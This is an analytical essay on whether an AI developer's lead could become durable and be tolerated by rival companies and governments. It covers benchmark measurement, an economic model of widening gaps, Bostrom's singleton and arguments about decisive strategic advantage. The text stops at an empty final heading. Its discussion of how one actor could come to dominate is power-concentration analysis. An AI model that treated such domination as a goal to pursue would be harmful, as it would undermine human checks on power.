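# Whether a leading AI developer's dominance could be stable, and what rivals would tolerate

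## What it means for a lead to be stable

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and at any moment one of them is ahead of the rest. Researchers in AI governance ask what would happen if one developer got well ahead, and whether competing companies, its own government or foreign governments could and would stop it. The gap might also close or widen without any of them intervening.

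The question reached a wide audience in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported a claim by the investor Gavin Baker that Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said it might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker had heard this second-hand, and Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing power, but that this is a long way from only one or a few companies existing. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes a better documented claim, from the deck Anthropic sent to investors in 2023, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

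### Durability and toleration

The leading developer is the company or state project with the most capable AI systems at a given time. Its lead is the gap between it and the next developer, which can be measured in time (how many months the follower needs to match today's best system) or in capability (how much more the leader's system can do now). A leader is dominant if no single rival can close that gap within the time that matters to that rival. A company with one year of cash left has one year to catch up, while a government worried about its nuclear deterrent has until the leader can threaten that deterrent, which may be much longer. Several rivals working together may be able to close a gap that none of them could close alone.

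A lead is stable if it is both durable and tolerated. A durable lead is one that would persist if nobody acted to end it. A lead is tolerated if those able to contest it choose not to.

Ordinary competition falls under durability. A competitor that catches up by training its next model on its usual schedule has eroded the lead without contesting it. A rival contests a lead when it takes an expensive or risky step that it would not otherwise have taken, such as selling at a loss, seizing a company or sabotaging a data centre. The distinction is sometimes unclear. A price cut, for example, could be ordinary competition or an attempt to contest the lead.

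OpenAI held a lead that others tolerated, but it did not last. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, which relays an article from *The Economist*, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion, almost three times Anthropic's. No government broke OpenAI up. Anthropic won the market for AI agents that write software, and Goldman Sachs now forecasts 2026 revenue of $53 billion for Anthropic, against an expected $35 billion for OpenAI. (Goldman is the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, and Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners as revenue while OpenAI leaves out the partners' cut, so the true gap is probably smaller.) Leads in capability have been at least as fragile. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber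 Model* said the frontier had "changed hands again" when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model performance. Fable led only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the leaders were tied, according to the newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The opposite case, a lead that would last but that others refuse to accept, is so far hypothetical for AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States whose small initial advantage compounds into a large one. Foreign governments that expect to end up at America's mercy might take preventive action, meaning they would harm a rival's project now to avoid being weaker later. Some might risk nuclear war to do it. A lead that would keep growing if left alone could therefore end within a week.

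The more durable a lead looks, the less likely rivals are to tolerate it. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may believe an American advantage would be temporary, in which case they need much less reassurance, because promises of good behaviour only have to hold until the situation changes. Conversely, anything that persuades rivals a lead will last also persuades them to act soon. Anthropic wrote its line about being too far ahead to catch for investors, who would welcome it, but a competitor or a foreign ministry would see it as bad news.

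A leader can also survive without anybody tolerating it, if its opponents are too slow to stop it. The post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* (2026) proposes that an actor becomes unstoppable if it passes a self-sustaining threshold of power before those it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. Its historical cases include Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany. Both moved faster than their opponents could organise, and both lost once expansion slowed and unlikely allies such as the United States and the Soviet Union had time to join forces. A few wars chosen with hindsight are weak evidence for a general law, and an army crossing a border is far easier to notice than a training run inside a company.

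### Three kinds of rival

A rival, in what follows, is any actor able to contest the leader's position, so the word covers governments as well as companies.

Competing companies could lose their market, and then their independence if they can stay in business only by buying from the leader. The escape-velocity post interprets a price war started by Meta, and joint support by large AI companies for open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), as the first attempts to fight back against Anthropic. That may be right, but companies also cut prices for ordinary commercial reasons, and OpenAI has been offering discounts to corporate customers simply to win them from Anthropic.

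The home government, meaning the one with legal authority over the leading developer, would lose that authority in practice if the developer could refuse its demands. Segal describes one such conflict in *The AI Balance of Power*. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply chain risk, even as American forces relied on its Claude model in operations in Iran. *Two Anthropics* recounts that a federal judge issued a temporary injunction against the department on 26 March 2026. Segal considers it an open question whether firms or the state should govern AI.

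Foreign governments could lose their security. The worst fear for an adversary of the United States is what Patell and Guest call trampling, in which the leader's government uses its superiority to undermine another country's survival. Allies have a milder worry about losing access. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign use of Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the British government has since been assessing how much losing the best American models would harm the country. Britain has good reason to dislike depending on another country's lead, but nobody expects it to attack a data centre, and it has so far responded by spending money on its own hardware and a sovereign AI fund.

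### Company or state project

The stability of a lead depends heavily on whether the leading developer is a company or a state project. A government can regulate a company, buy from it or take it over, so it can end the company's lead while keeping the country's. A state project has no such outside check, and whoever controls the most capable AI also commands the army.

Foreign governments may not distinguish between an American company's lead in AI and the American government's. Patell and Guest consider the objection that American companies, not the American government, are building powerful AI. They reply that the government can buy what it needs from companies that remain independent, and already does. The Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies and the government could also grow closer over time, and even if they don't,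 adversaries might wrongly believe that they are close.

That last possibility has a precedent. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The program could only play Go, but the Chinese military took its win very seriously. Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) found that the People's Liberation Army held high-level seminars and symposiums about the match, and that its strategists saw it as proof that AI could one day help command a war. Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025) measured the effect using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. It used synthetic control, which combines comparison cases to estimate what would have happened without an event, and found that military publications on AI rose significantly after the match. In a passage that Patell and Guest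 quote, Xiao concludes that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

This is good evidence of how one military judged American strength, but not much evidence of whether China would attack a company to stop it, since the army responded by studying and publishing. The case is also ten years old. In 2026, foreign observers saw evidence for both views when a company defied its government in the Pentagon dispute and when the government decided in June who abroad could use the company's model. A cautious military planner would probably give more weight to the June restriction, because it shows what Washington can do whenever it wants to.

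### Bostrom's singleton

The question in its present form goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far surpasses human beings. One chapter asks whether a single project could dictate the future. Bostrom argues that it could if it had a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis). Later writers include permanence in the definition. Patell and Guest use the term for the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt, as many others do, that AI will give anyone such an advantage.

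In Bostrom's account, whether a project gets there depends on how far ahead it is of the next one. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading group summary of the chapter, says that leading technology projects have historically been ahead by a few months to a few years. A lead of a few months would normally matter little, but if AI progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts just behind could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom also expected governments to take an interest. A large power that saw this coming might monitor or take control of the project, although it could easily miss a small and secret one.

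The researcher Paul Christiano answered in the same summary that new technologies normally spread, because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and usually earns more by selling the tool than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Budgets have grown since 2014, and on the same arithmetic a developer spending $50 billion a year would need a 200-fold rise, which is still enormous.

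A winner might use its advantage to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise kept out of sight would all qualify. Bostrom found the idea attractive because a singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that separate powers cannot solve between them. He also warned that if a singleton went bad, there would be nobody outside it to overtake it, intervene or take in the people who flee, as other states can when one state goes bad.

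Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable", but he used "stable" in a narrower sense than the one defined above. His singleton lasts because it can suppress every challenger, for instance by using its technological superiority to keep others from catching up. It doesn't need rivals to tolerate it, because none are left who could contest it. Rivals of a less powerful leader can still choose whether to tolerate it, and they have most reason to resist when it tries to become a singleton. Bostrom warned that forming a singleton by force, while opponents keep significant powers, could be risky and cause serious losses.

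### How to judge a particular lead

The first step in judging whether a lead is stable is to measure it, since a developer that is ahead on one index may be level with its rivals on another. The second is to ask whether the gap would grow or shrink if nobody interfered. This has to be settled before any question about rivals, because a rival that expects to catch up can simply wait.

Rivals need separate treatment because they have different things to lose and different means of acting. For competing companies and the home government, the question is what they would accept or permit. For foreign governments, the questions are what the lead would allow its holder to do to them and at what point they would act to prevent it. We need to answer these questions before we can weigh what the leader could promise rivals and whether its use of the lead makes those promises believable.

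## Measuring the lead

Researchers measure a developer's lead by test scores, the length of task its models can finish, computing power, or revenue. Which developer is ahead often depends on the measure, and the size of the lead depends on it more.

### What each measure captures

Most published comparisons use a capability index, which combines many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI computes its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from more than 50 benchmarks, running some itself and taking other scores from developers and benchmark creators. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. Epoch reports that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

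Tests are tidier than real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If the best two models both fail at a job, the gap between them matters little to whoever needs the job done.

A task horizon is easier to interpret than an index score. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a four-hour horizon can handle tasks twice as long as a model with a two-hour horizon. However, the method works best for self-contained software problems with clear scoring, and testers must keep writing tasks long enough that the best models fail some of them. Once those models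 finish nearly all the tasks, the test gives only a lower bound on their horizons and can no longer separate the leader from the runner-up.

Computing power is a poor guide to who is ahead now. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation to train as GPT-5, which came out a month later, yet Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the computation. A developer's stock of chips is a better guide to next year's lead than to this year's, because it limits how many experiments the developer can run and how large its next model can be.

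Revenue depends on price and reliability as well as capability. Forecasts put Anthropic's 2026 revenue well above OpenAI's, although OpenAI's models topped the ECI for much of the year. Revenue still matters because it pays for the next round of chips.

### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, and the longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

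Companies have held the lead for longer than individual models have. When o1 took the top spot, it replaced another OpenAI model, o1-mini, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Based on Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI also appears to have led for the fourteen months from April 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The margins were small. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

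OpenAI was still narrowly ahead in September 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol 162. At a rate of 14 points a year, Astra's two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

By late November, two models were tied at the top of Epoch's index. Globaia's chart of Epoch's scores puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches it. A rise from 166 to 174 in about ten weeks would be roughly three times the usual pace. The same chart puts GPT-4 at 122, down from Epoch's score of 126 in the spring, so some of the rise may come from Epoch re-estimating the whole index.

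### How far behind the followers are

American developers have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The best open-weight models are closer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight increase from about three months in October 2025. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

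A four-month lag and an 8-point gap look inconsistent, because at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points. The two figures probably measure different things. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the level that open models have now reached, not the time open models will need to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. A rival deciding whether it can safely wait needs to know how long catching up will take, and the published lags measure that only if the follower keeps improving at the leader's pace.

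The true gap may also be larger, since developers can tune their models to public tests. The post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's estimate, four months would become nearly eight. The post also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap if the people running them rely on outside hosting companies that serve open models in a degraded form.

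### From months to capability

The importance of a gap in time depends on how fast the systems are improving. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader's systems better by a factor of 2^(L/D). "Capability" here must be a quantity that doubles, such as the task horizon. (The ECI rises by roughly the same number of points each year, so the formula does not apply to it directly.)

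Recent estimates put the doubling time of the task horizon at about four months. At that rate, a lead equal to the median tenure of seven weeks, or 1.6 months, lets the leader handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as its nearest competitor can (2^(1.6/4)). Customers would pay for that advantage, but it would give foreign military planners little reason to worry.

Suppose AI systems take over much of AI research and progress runs ten times faster, so D falls to 0.4 months, or about twelve days. If the follower is still 1.6 months behind, the factor is 2^(1.6/0.4) = 2^4 = 16.

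| Gap | Months | Factor when D is 4 months | Factor at ten times the speed, same calendar gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of the ECI | 1.6 | 1.3 | 16 |
| Open-weight behind closed models | 4 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| Chinese behind American models, average | 7 | 3.4 | about 185,000 |

A lead that is trivial at today's pace could become very large if progress sped up, even if the lead stayed the same length in time. The largest number in the table is not a forecast, because progress at that speed would run into shortages of chips, electricity or data long before seven months were up. A model that can handle tasks 16 times as long also does not give its owner 16 times the money or military strength.

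The calendar gap may not stay the same. The factor of 16 is right if the leader gets AI systems that speed up research tenfold and the follower works at the old pace until it gets equally good ones seven weeks later. If both get them at once, the follower speeds up too, so a gap of 1.6 months of work shrinks to about five days and the factor falls back to 1.3. The gap could also widen, for instance if the leader stops selling its best systems and the follower can't build its own. Faster research would hardly shorten some delays, such as the time needed to build a data centre or get chips delivered. These would slow both sides, but they would hurt the follower more if the leader already had its chips.

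The size of a future lead depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and who gets the benefit. That is a separate question from how large the lead is now, and from whether a factor of 16 would let a company overpower a state.

### How the measurement goes wrong

Re-estimating an index can retroactively change which model was in the lead. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro, and that this was Anthropic's first lead there in over a year. In Epoch AI's later data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Fable 5 scores 161.0, so Fable 5 is no longer on the list of models that have led. Epoch's confidence interval for each model is more than ten points wide. These intervals probably overstate the uncertainty about the gap, because the two models share some of the error, but 0.3 points is far too small a difference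 to settle which was ahead.

Two indices can also rank the same models differently at the same time. In September 2026 Epoch ranked GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1, while the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. Artificial Analysis had just revised its index, improving the grading and keeping some of the test data secret, which makes the index harder for developers to game.

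The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that an index with more coding tests would favour Anthropic. Lee found the same split in September, when Astra set a record in maths but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a new benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering. Two companies could lead at once, each in the field that matters to its own customers. A government worried about cyberattacks, for example, may care far more about a lead in cyber capability than one in legal work.

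Some test set-ups help one developer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it using a "provider adapter", a layer of software that surrounds the model and is unavailable to rival developers. The model scored 62.7% on the neutral set-up. Comparing one company's adapter score with another's neutral score would mostly measure the effect of the adapter.

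The adapter results also illustrate saturation, where models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2%, which makes them look almost equal. On the neutral set-up, they scored 70.3% and 54.9%. A follower that reaches 98% on a saturated test may therefore still be far behind.

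Developers' own comparisons need even more care. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which Fable had switched to a fallback model. The cost comparison also used Fable at its maximum effort setting and Astra at a lower one.

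### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public indices mostly cover publicly available models, which may not include a developer's best system. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch warns that the true lag of open-weight models behind closed ones may exceed four months, because closed developers keep some advanced models unreleased.

Some of these models are available only to approved customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A test of Fable's hacking ability may therefore measure its safeguards rather than the underlying model's ability. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and the model found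 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, PYMNTS reports. The indices cover such models unevenly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has a cyber score for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but no general score.

Some models are never released. Live Science notes that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, its best model was probably one that no public index covered.

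Hidden models can make the true lead larger or smaller than the public one, since followers have them too. Suppose the leader's internal system is three months ahead of its public one and the follower's is one month ahead. If the public gap is 1.6 months, the true gap is 3.6 months. The extra two months raise the factor from 1.3 to about 1.9 at today's pace, which hardly matters, but from 16 to about 500 at ten times that pace. If the follower is holding back more, the apparent leader could be behind without knowing it. As progress speeds up, outsiders can infer less from published scores, and a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research has less reason to publish any.

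Outside testers can narrow this blind spot. Anthropic had external evaluators, including METR and the AI Security Institute, test Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. But such tests leave out models that a developer never plans to release. A foreign government has even less information, and would have to estimate the lead from chip purchases, electricity use and spies' reports.

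## Whether a lead grows or shrinks if nobody interferes

In most past technologies, competitors caught up with the early leaders by copying, hiring and investing. AI may be different, because a better system can help build the next one and earn the money to pay for it.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, uses one model in which a lead can grow or shrink. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance within the relevant period, whatever feasible policies it adopts. The term refers only to resources, so its holder could be a hundred times richer than the follower without being able or willing to dominate anyone by force.

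### How the RAND model works

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive their technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much work AI does in each economy. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in how much AI their chips and data centres can run. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are equal and 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's.

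Together the gaps produce an income gap, Δy. If investment quickly follows productivity, Δy is simply Δx + Δz. The gaps then change each year as follows:

- change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)
- change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)
- change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | What it stands for | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
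| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from use, which improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Better technology leading to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Income paying for more hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | Scarce hardware holding back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

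A negative λ means that a gap shrinks if nothing adds to it. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years as the follower copies and catches up. A positive λx means that the better the leader's technology is, the faster the leader improves it. Sytsma uses this to represent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress speeds up.

### When the gap widens

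A lead can grow even if λx is negative. Suppose that the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. The technology gap widens the deployment gap by ρΔx a year, while the deployment gap fades at its own rate, so it settles at about ρΔx/|λz|. Learning from that extra use then adds βρΔx/|λz| a year to the technology gap, which meanwhile loses |λx|Δx as knowledge spreads. The gap grows if the gain exceeds the loss:

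βρ > λxλz

Customers use the better product more, and the developer uses what it learns from them to improve the product further. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. It does not require AI to do any AI research.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can run only as much AI as its chips allow, so wider demand no longer helps it directly. It has to turn income into chips, chips into use, and use into better technology. That loop widens the gap if

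βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Scarce chips usually slow the leader down, but they can also protect it, because a richer leader can buy capacity faster than the follower and learn more from using it. If the leader's advantage is already compounding, slow investment gives the follower more time before the income gap becomes large, but doesn't stop the compounding.

### A lead that could go either way

In the "stable gap", one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all three λ are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows because βρ (0.08) is larger than λxλz (0.0225). With scarce hardware, it shrinks because βμ (0.01) is smaller than λx(λh + μ), which is −0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015.

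The equations imply that with plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gap eventually doubles about every five years. At that rate, a twofold lead becomes fourfold in five years and sixteenfold in ten. With scarce hardware, the logarithmic gap takes about 32 years to halve, so a twofold lead would still be more than 1.5-fold after 20 years. Economists would call this convergence, but for most purposes the lead would be durable.

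On these numbers, the leader's hardware gap grows to only about 30% of its deployment gap, so demand soon exceeds the supply of chips and the lead begins its slow decline. The result also depends on β. If β were above 0.3 instead of 0.2, the lead would grow even when hardware is scarce, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no empirical precedent for estimating β.

### What the simulations found

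Because many of the numbers are unknown, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly.

In every combination, between 20% and 24% of the runs converged. The share that reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow capital, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast capital. A longer head start made the outcome more extreme but hardly changed how often the economies diverged. If the leader had a hundred times the follower's income and spent 10% of it on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

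About 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap included an intelligence explosion. In the remaining 82 runs, the gap came from reinvestment in hardware in 80 cases and from the flywheel alone in two. In runs that began with a flywheel, hardware usually ran short as deployment grew.

Sytsma drew each parameter uniformly from a chosen range, which treats extreme values as being as likely as moderate ones, so these shares are not probabilities. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so λx was positive in about five-eighths of the draws. Because λz is always negative, all of those draws diverged. Most of the 80% that diverged therefore did so because of where Sytsma set the limits for λx.

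About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, only about 5% reached that gap, and more than half converged. Divergence was often mild. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

The upper limit for λx is itself doubtful. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and chose four. Assuming that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself, gives 0.53 a year. But a leader that progresses at a constant, faster rate adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year, which is what φ describes. A positive λx makes the gap grow much more explosively,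 because it adds more each year as the gap widens, and it requires the leader's speed-up to keep increasing.

The model also favours divergence by assuming that AI can replace human workers in every task and that catch-up stays equally strong however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster from further behind, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. The simulations show that ordinary economic feedback could make a lead decisive, but they give little reason to expect this unless AI research becomes self-reinforcing and does so mostly for the leader.

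### Followers that act late

Sytsma also tested two policies for a follower that waits until the leader's income is five times its own. Full-stack denial slows the leader's research and cuts its access to chips and supply chains. Ecosystem containment uses standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's products out of other countries' markets.

| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
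|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

In runs with an intelligence explosion, denial that failed to prevent a hundredfold gap delayed it by only about a year. Strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of these runs if the follower started at the earliest point Sytsma tested. A follower can wait longer and still succeed if the lead is built on reinvestment.

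The right-hand column comes from only about 80 runs. Sytsma chose how much each policy would change the parameters. The simulations also assume that the leader doesn't retaliate and that the policy costs the follower nothing. The difference between the two columns is more credible than any single percentage. Denial mostly disrupts the steps that turn better technology into income, and in an intelligence explosion the technology keeps improving itself without those steps.

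### What changes when the leader is a company

Sytsma's economies have separate workforces, investors and chip supplies. Competing AI companies share many of these, so knowledge spreads between them more easily.

An engineer who helped train the leader's last model can join a competitor. Contracts can stop the engineer from taking documents, but not from remembering which expensive experiments failed. Publishing research makes a method available to everyone at once. Someone who steals a model's trained parameters gets a working copy without training it, but doesn't necessarily learn how to build the next one.

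A follower can also learn from the leader's product through distillation, in which it sends the leader's model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce those answers independently. It can bring the follower close to a model that the leader has already released, but it doesn't supply the chips or methods needed to overtake the leader. The leader can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, or prevent it by keeping its best model private and giving up the revenue from that model.

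All of these channels make λx more negative. The fastest diffusion in Sytsma's range, −0.30, halves the technology gap in 2.3 years. If the gap between companies halved in one year, λx would be −0.69. In the "stable gap" case, λxλz would then rise from 0.0225 to 0.104, more than the 0.08 on the other side, and the lead would shrink even with plentiful hardware. Nobody has measured λx directly for companies, but followers now take a few months to match a frontier model, which suggests that it is strongly negative.

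Customers can leave a company more easily than an economy can stop using its own AI. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, which shows how quickly a lead in deployment can fade. But a company can keep everything it learns from its customers to itself, which strengthens the flywheel while it lasts.

Companies also differ from countries in how they fund their spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside investors, not customers, pay for most of what AI companies spend. If investors believe in a follower, it can therefore buy as many chips as the leader even with little revenue. That weakens the link between income and hardware that Sytsma's reinvestment loop depends on. If investors abandoned the followers, the link could become stronger than it is for a country. A single company can also spend its growing revenue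 on chips without raising their price much. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this reinvestment loop is already operating.

### Whether gradual progress could still produce a decisive lead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could come to dominate through gradual progress, without the sudden jump in capability that many skeptics assume it would need. A later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, gives an improved version of the argument and then explains why Kokotajlo no longer accepts it.

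The argument starts from the Industrial Revolution, when a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough to overpower everyone else. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, the necessary lead should shrink in proportion, to between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are common in technology, so a company that kept one through a few years of rapid progress might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo suggested that nobody managed this in the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to learn from an entire economy. An AI company could keep its ideas inside one organisation, and would need to do so for only a few years.

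Kokotajlo mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 120 ideas that the follower lacks, and the field as a whole finds ten a month. The leader is a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a month and shares nearly all of them, the same 120 ideas put the leader little more than a month ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need a lead of 1,200 ideas.

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on how much progress happens in private. If every project kept its ideas private, the leader's advantage in ideas would grow, but its lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between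 them shrinks dramatically.

Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible. He guesses that a company would probably get one if it was doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The review also reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued against the original 2019 post, accepted that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Sytsma cites that post to support the claim that gradual progress can produce a decisive lead, but doesn't mention the retraction.

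A reader's comment on the review offers a better defence of the original conclusion. Staff moves, leaks and espionage depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as the technology. If research ran ten times faster, an engineer who took three months to change jobs would arrive with knowledge that was, in effect, two and a half years out of date. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether the effect would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

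So far, the main followers have kept pace. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, Anthropic led in March 2026 with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. On the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. But the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one on the same leaderboard grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%, so followers don't always catch up. Preferences between chat answers also may not reveal much about who is ahead in automating research.

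### How much AI speeds up AI research

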